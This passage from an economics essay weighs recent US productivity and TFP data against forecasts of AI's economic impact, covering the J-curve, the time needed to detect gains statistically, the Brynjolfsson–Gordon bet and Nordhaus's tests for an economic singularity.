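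However, the "before" period may be the wrong comparison. After both waves, growth was 0.4 points lower than before them. If growth from older sources was already fading, the technologies added more than the fifth column shows, perhaps as much as the last column shows. If the waves brought forward investment that firms would have made later, the technologies added less, and two cases are too few to show which happened.

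The timing is the weakest part of the comparison with electricity, which took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning (in which computers find patterns in data instead of following written rules) became the main approach to AI, so they place the gains in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s. Aghion and Bunel also suggest why the parallel could fail. They blame part of the slowdown after the computer boom on dominant technology firms that discouraged new competitors, and those firms are already dominant at the start of the AI wave.

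### Feedback that can stop

Each error came from measuring a feedback while it was operating, such as larger populations producing faster growth or cheaper computers producing more investment, and assuming that it would continue at the same strength. Growth models of AI have weaker evidence, because the feedback they depend on, in which output pays for more AI researchers, has barely begun. Their estimates of its strength come from decades when people did the research.

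These models also hold constant the share of output that society spends on machines and research, much as the 1960 formula did not allow for parents choosing smaller families. A very rich society might prefer to consume more or to restrict AI, which would make growth slower than the equations imply. Extrapolation can also underestimate growth, since an economist who extends 2 percent growth for another century assumes that society will never again be able to turn more output into more workers.

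A good track record would not show which mistake a forecaster is making. The 1960 formula predicted successfully for more than thirty years and was most accurate around 1993, when it began to fail.

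## What productivity figures show so far, and whether they can tell the methods apart

Productivity figures for 2026 already count against the boldest forecasts about AI, but they can't yet distinguish the modest forecasts from each other or from no effect. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly release of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses, which make up most of the private economy, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.4 percent over the year. The third-quarter pace was the fastest since 2020.

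These figures replaced preliminary estimates of 3.6 percent for the quarter and 2.1 percent for the year. Revisions of this size are common and go in both directions. In June, BLS cut its estimate for the first quarter from 0.8 to 0.3 percent (Quartz 2026). In March, BLS (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That change and a new quarter of data raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

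Official figures may undercount hours worked. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) notes that the records BLS uses to correct its job counts leave out unauthorised immigrants, many of whom still work. If this omission made the change in official hours over three years 1 percent too low, measured productivity growth would be about a third of a percentage point a year too high.

TFP, the measure that task accounting predicts, has grown more slowly. BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* reports growth of 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. TFP can also rise because people and machines work harder, which economists call higher utilisation. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* removes an estimate of this effect. In the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP grew 1.1 percent before the adjustment and fell 0.4 percent after it. The fall is probably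 noise, because technology rarely gets worse.

In the euro area, TFP grew by about 0.5 percent a year over the decade before the forecasts, according to a European Central Bank paper that Cunningham summarises. If AI adds 0.3 points a year, as the paper forecasts, that rate would rise by more than half.

### Machines bought and machines used

Spending on AI infrastructure can raise GDP without making anyone who uses AI more productive. If an American company pays local builders $100 for a data centre, GDP rises by $100, but if it buys a $100 server from Taiwan, the imports offset the investment and GDP stays the same. Once the server is running, workers have more capital, so labour productivity rises. TFP rises only if the economy gets more out of the server than it cost to provide.

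*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Total private fixed investment grew 7.1 percent in the first quarter, and information technology as a whole contributed 7.6 points, so all other investment together shrank, as it did in the next two quarters. But the boost to GDP was much smaller, because Asian factories make most of the chips and servers.

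*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) extends the calculation to early 2026 and subtracts net imports. AI-related spending still added meaningfully to growth, though the amount varied widely by quarter. The spending categories also include ordinary office computers and software, and researchers disagree about what to count. A St. Louis Fed breakdown that the Richmond Fed describes includes research and development, while Soto and colleagues count power facilities instead.

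For the economy as a whole, Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, separates the sources of growth in output per hour.

| | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, percent a year | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Of which more capital and higher utilisation | not given | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Of which TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

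Annual growth in output per hour has risen by about one percentage point. More capital and more intensive use of it explain roughly 0.6 points of the increase, and total factor productivity (TFP) explains 0.2. If AI caused all of the TFP acceleration, its contribution would be about three times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points and slightly below the OECD's lowest estimate of 0.25. Carollo and colleagues doubt that AI caused much of it, because most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread.

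Data centres will also add to GDP as they begin to sell computing, and Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that these sales could soon add about as much as the investment has. The sales would show that customers are willing to pay for AI, but not how much more those customers produce.

Where productivity gains occur also affects how long they keep raising GDP. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, find that a sector's Domar weight predicts the immediate effect of a productivity gain well but predicts the effect in later years less well. A gain in construction keeps raising GDP because other firms invest in buildings, whereas a gain in restaurants has almost no later effect. Goods producers account for less than a third of American GDP, yet over three years their productivity gains have larger total effects than those of services. AI has so far spread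 fastest in office work, so its gains may lead to less later growth than equal gains in factories, unless much of the cheaper office work is used to produce new software and equipment.

### Looking for AI in the industries that use it

Forecasts also differ in where the gains occur, so economists can compare industries instead of waiting for the effect to show up in the national total. If AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to national growth, all of it from industries that make up a quarter of the economy, growth in those industries would be 2 points higher, which is much easier to detect.

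The evidence is mixed. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which contains information, finance and professional services, than in the others, but the trends in all three groups have changed little. Li finds that, overall, industries that adopted AI faster do not contribute more to national productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. Professional services does, but information, finance and education do not.

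The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (October 2026) is more encouraging. Since generative AI arrived, output per hour in that sector has grown far faster than it used to and far faster than in the economy as a whole. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li, who measured contributions to the national total in 2024 and 2025. An industry that produces 6 percent of output and grows 5 points faster adds only 0.3 points to the total. Software already accounted for half of labour productivity growth before ChatGPT, so fast growth in the information sector is also weak evidence of something new.

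Highfill and Samuels (2026) work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. GDP has no separate entry for AI. In the baseline model of their paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, although an alternative model qualifies that result.

Firms may not be using AI enough yet for it to show up in productivity figures. About a quarter of American businesses use it, and more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that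 37 percent of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Task accounting can turn these numbers into a rough estimate of what AI should have added by now. With Acemoglu's exposure and labour share, the newer 45 percent saving on labour, and a quarter of exposed work done with AI, the gain is:

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.45 × 0.535 = 0.012

Spread over the four years since ChatGPT came out, that is 0.3 points a year if every firm that uses AI uses it for all its exposed work. If firms use it for only a third of that work, the gain is 0.1 points a year. TFP varies so much that the 0.2-point rise in its growth is consistent with either figure, and with no gain from AI at all.

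### How long the data would take to decide

Annual TFP growth from 2021 to 2025 was 3.9, −1.1, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 percent. Labour productivity growth in the same years, from BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, was 2.0, −1.6, 2.3, 3.0 and 2.2 percent. Both series have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The pandemic inflated that figure, and 1 point is a reasonable assumption for calmer times.

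Averaging over several years shrinks the noise in proportion to the square root of the number of years. By the usual statistical standard, a gain stands out once it is twice the noise that remains:

years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ gain)²

For a gain of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1 point, that is (2 ÷ 0.5)², or 16 years.

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Years needed if the standard deviation is 1 point | Years needed if it is 1.8 points |
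|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 800 | about 2,600 |
| European Central Bank, for the euro area | 0.3 | 44 | 144 |
| A gain of half a point | 0.5 | 16 | 52 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 | 9 | 28 |
| A gain of one point | 1.0 | 4 | 13 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improving like computers | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. After 16 years, a true gain of 0.5 points would pass the test only about half the time, and it would take 32 years to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The formula also assumes that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If they estimate that rate from 2005 to 2022 data, the 16-year wait grows to more than a century. Passing the test also wouldn't show that AI caused the gain.

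Comparing industries is a much quicker way to detect AI's effect than tracking the whole economy. If AI adds 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the most exposed quarter of the economy, and growth there varies by 2 points from year to year, four years of data are enough. The comparison still has to allow for differences in industry trends that predate AI.

Data revisions matter most for the smallest forecasts. BLS's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (December 2025) raised the estimate of 2024 TFP growth in the private business sector by 0.2 percentage points, nearly three times the yearly gain that Acemoglu predicts from AI.

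The 1990s show that even a large acceleration in productivity is hard to recognise at the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance that the economy is in a fast period using labour productivity, but only 21 percent using TFP. With data only up to 1997, when the computer boom had already begun, the odds were also rising but inconclusive, and higher for labour productivity than for TFP. One precedent is weak support for expecting another boom, though, and the figures economists had in 1997 were rougher than the revised ones the model used.

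### Which predictions are under strain

The fast simulation by Jones and Tonetti, in which all machines improve as quickly as computers have, fits the data worst. In it, income per person starts out growing at 4.2 percent a year. By Li's figures, real GDP grew 2.1 percent in the year to mid-2026, and income per person grew more slowly because the population also grew. The simulation therefore doesn't describe today's economy, though machines could still start to improve that fast later. The slow simulation, in which growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent by 2075, fits well, but its forecast for this decade is almost the same as a forecast of no change.

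The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues are easier to check because they reach only to 2030. If GDP in 2026 is still close to its path without AI, it would have to grow by about 2.4 percent a year until 2030 to match their lowest scenario, 4 percent to match the middle one and 9 percent to match the highest. Only the lowest rate resembles recent growth. The middle scenario would require growth like that of the late 1990s, starting almost immediately.

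Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points can't be tested with national data, but one of its inputs may be too low. He expected firms to use AI on 23 percent of exposed tasks after ten years, and about the same share of firms already use it. The share of firms using AI is not the share of tasks they use it for, and light use saves little, so his estimate could still be right, but only if use stays light until 2034.

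Forecasts of 0.7 to 1 percentage point a year look plausible compared with the rise in output per hour but too high compared with growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points is for a later decade, so weak growth now is little evidence against it.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a valuable technology might lower measured productivity at first. Firms have to train staff and redesign jobs to use it, as they did with computers, and the national accounts mostly leave out the value this creates.

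Suppose 100 people make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops 10 percent, although the ten were making something of value. The next year all 100 are back in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, but the new method is only 15 percent more productive than the old one. On a chart, the dip followed by a larger rise looks like a J.

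For the whole economy, the error is roughly:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth ≈ a × growth of uncounted investment − b × growth of uncounted capital

Here a is uncounted investment as a share of output, and b is the share of income earned by the resulting uncounted capital. Early on, a might be 2 percent, with uncounted investment growing by 30 percent a year, and b might be 1 percent, with uncounted capital growing by 10 percent a year. Official figures would then understate growth by 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5 percentage points. If investment later levels off while b has reached 5 percent and the capital still grows by 10 percent a year, they would overstate growth by 0.5 points. This mismeasurement could therefore hide a gain as large as many forecasts predict.

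Brynjolfsson thinks gains from AI have begun to appear in productivity figures. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a blog post by a co-founder of his company, quotes him as saying that the 2025 figures show a move from the investment phase into "a harvest phase". The post also reports Rock's view that the gains come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to affect national figures.

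This reading doesn't fit the TFP figures so far. In the harvest phase, output rises without extra counted input, so measured TFP should grow quickly. But most of the acceleration since 2023 came from capital and utilisation, which growth accounting counts, and adjusted TFP fell over the latest year. TFP figures for the strong third quarter of 2026 could change this once they are available.

A proper test of the J-curve requires measuring the hidden investment, because otherwise weak growth can be read as the dip and strong growth as the rise, and no result could contradict the theory. Statisticians could survey how many hours firms spend on training, data and redesign, add the value of that work to output, and check whether the corrected TFP grows faster than the official figure. Researchers could also compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it later. If the theory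 is right, the early adopters should do worse for a while and then better. If they do neither, or if hidden spending turns out to be small, the J-curve can't explain why AI's gains are missing from the statistics.

### The wager and the forecasters

Brynjolfsson also has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm businesses averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that it had averaged 1.1 percent in the 2010s.

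According to the December BLS release, nonfarm productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. Brynjolfsson would win his bet if it grew only about 0.8 percent a year from now on, which makes him the clear favourite. But the bet counts productivity growth from any source, and growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so he could win with merely average growth this decade.

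Economists' forecasts for GDP growth are close to the recent pace. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, every group's median forecast was 2.5 percent a year, around the rate at which the San Francisco Fed finds American GDP has grown over the past three years. Conversable Economist expects the effect of AI on growth to stay modest for a decade or two. Many forecasters also expect the most capable AI to be decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it comes this century. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, said 2047.

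Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI itself. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94 percent by September.

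So far, underestimating AI's abilities has not led forecasters to underestimate GDP growth. Growth was 2.1 percent in the year to mid-2026, below the survey's median forecast. AI revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities should raise the share of work it can affect, but doubling that share would lift Acemoglu's estimate to only 0.13 percentage points a year.

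### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed warning signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) that could appear before GDP growth changes much. If machines are replacing people in a way that will make growth accelerate, capital's share of income should rise, the capital stock should grow faster and faster, and computing should take a growing share of income.

The computing test fails on existing data because computer owners' share of business income has fallen since 2000. The data-centre boom could reverse that decline, but only if the new machines generate enough income to outweigh falling prices.

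The evidence that capital growth is accelerating is weak at best. The San Francisco Fed's measure of capital input grew at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in each of the three quarters to early 2026 and 3.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is faster than output, which grew 2.4 percent over the same year, but one slightly higher quarter is not an acceleration. Purchases of computers can double without much effect on total capital input, because computers are a small part of the buildings and equipment that firms own.

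Income shares more clearly match what automation would produce. Workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving a record share for capital and profits. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent while hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation. But labour's share has been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations also rose 18.7 percent over the year, and wider profit margins reduce labour's share even without new automation. To tell automation from market power, economists could check whether labour's share is falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.
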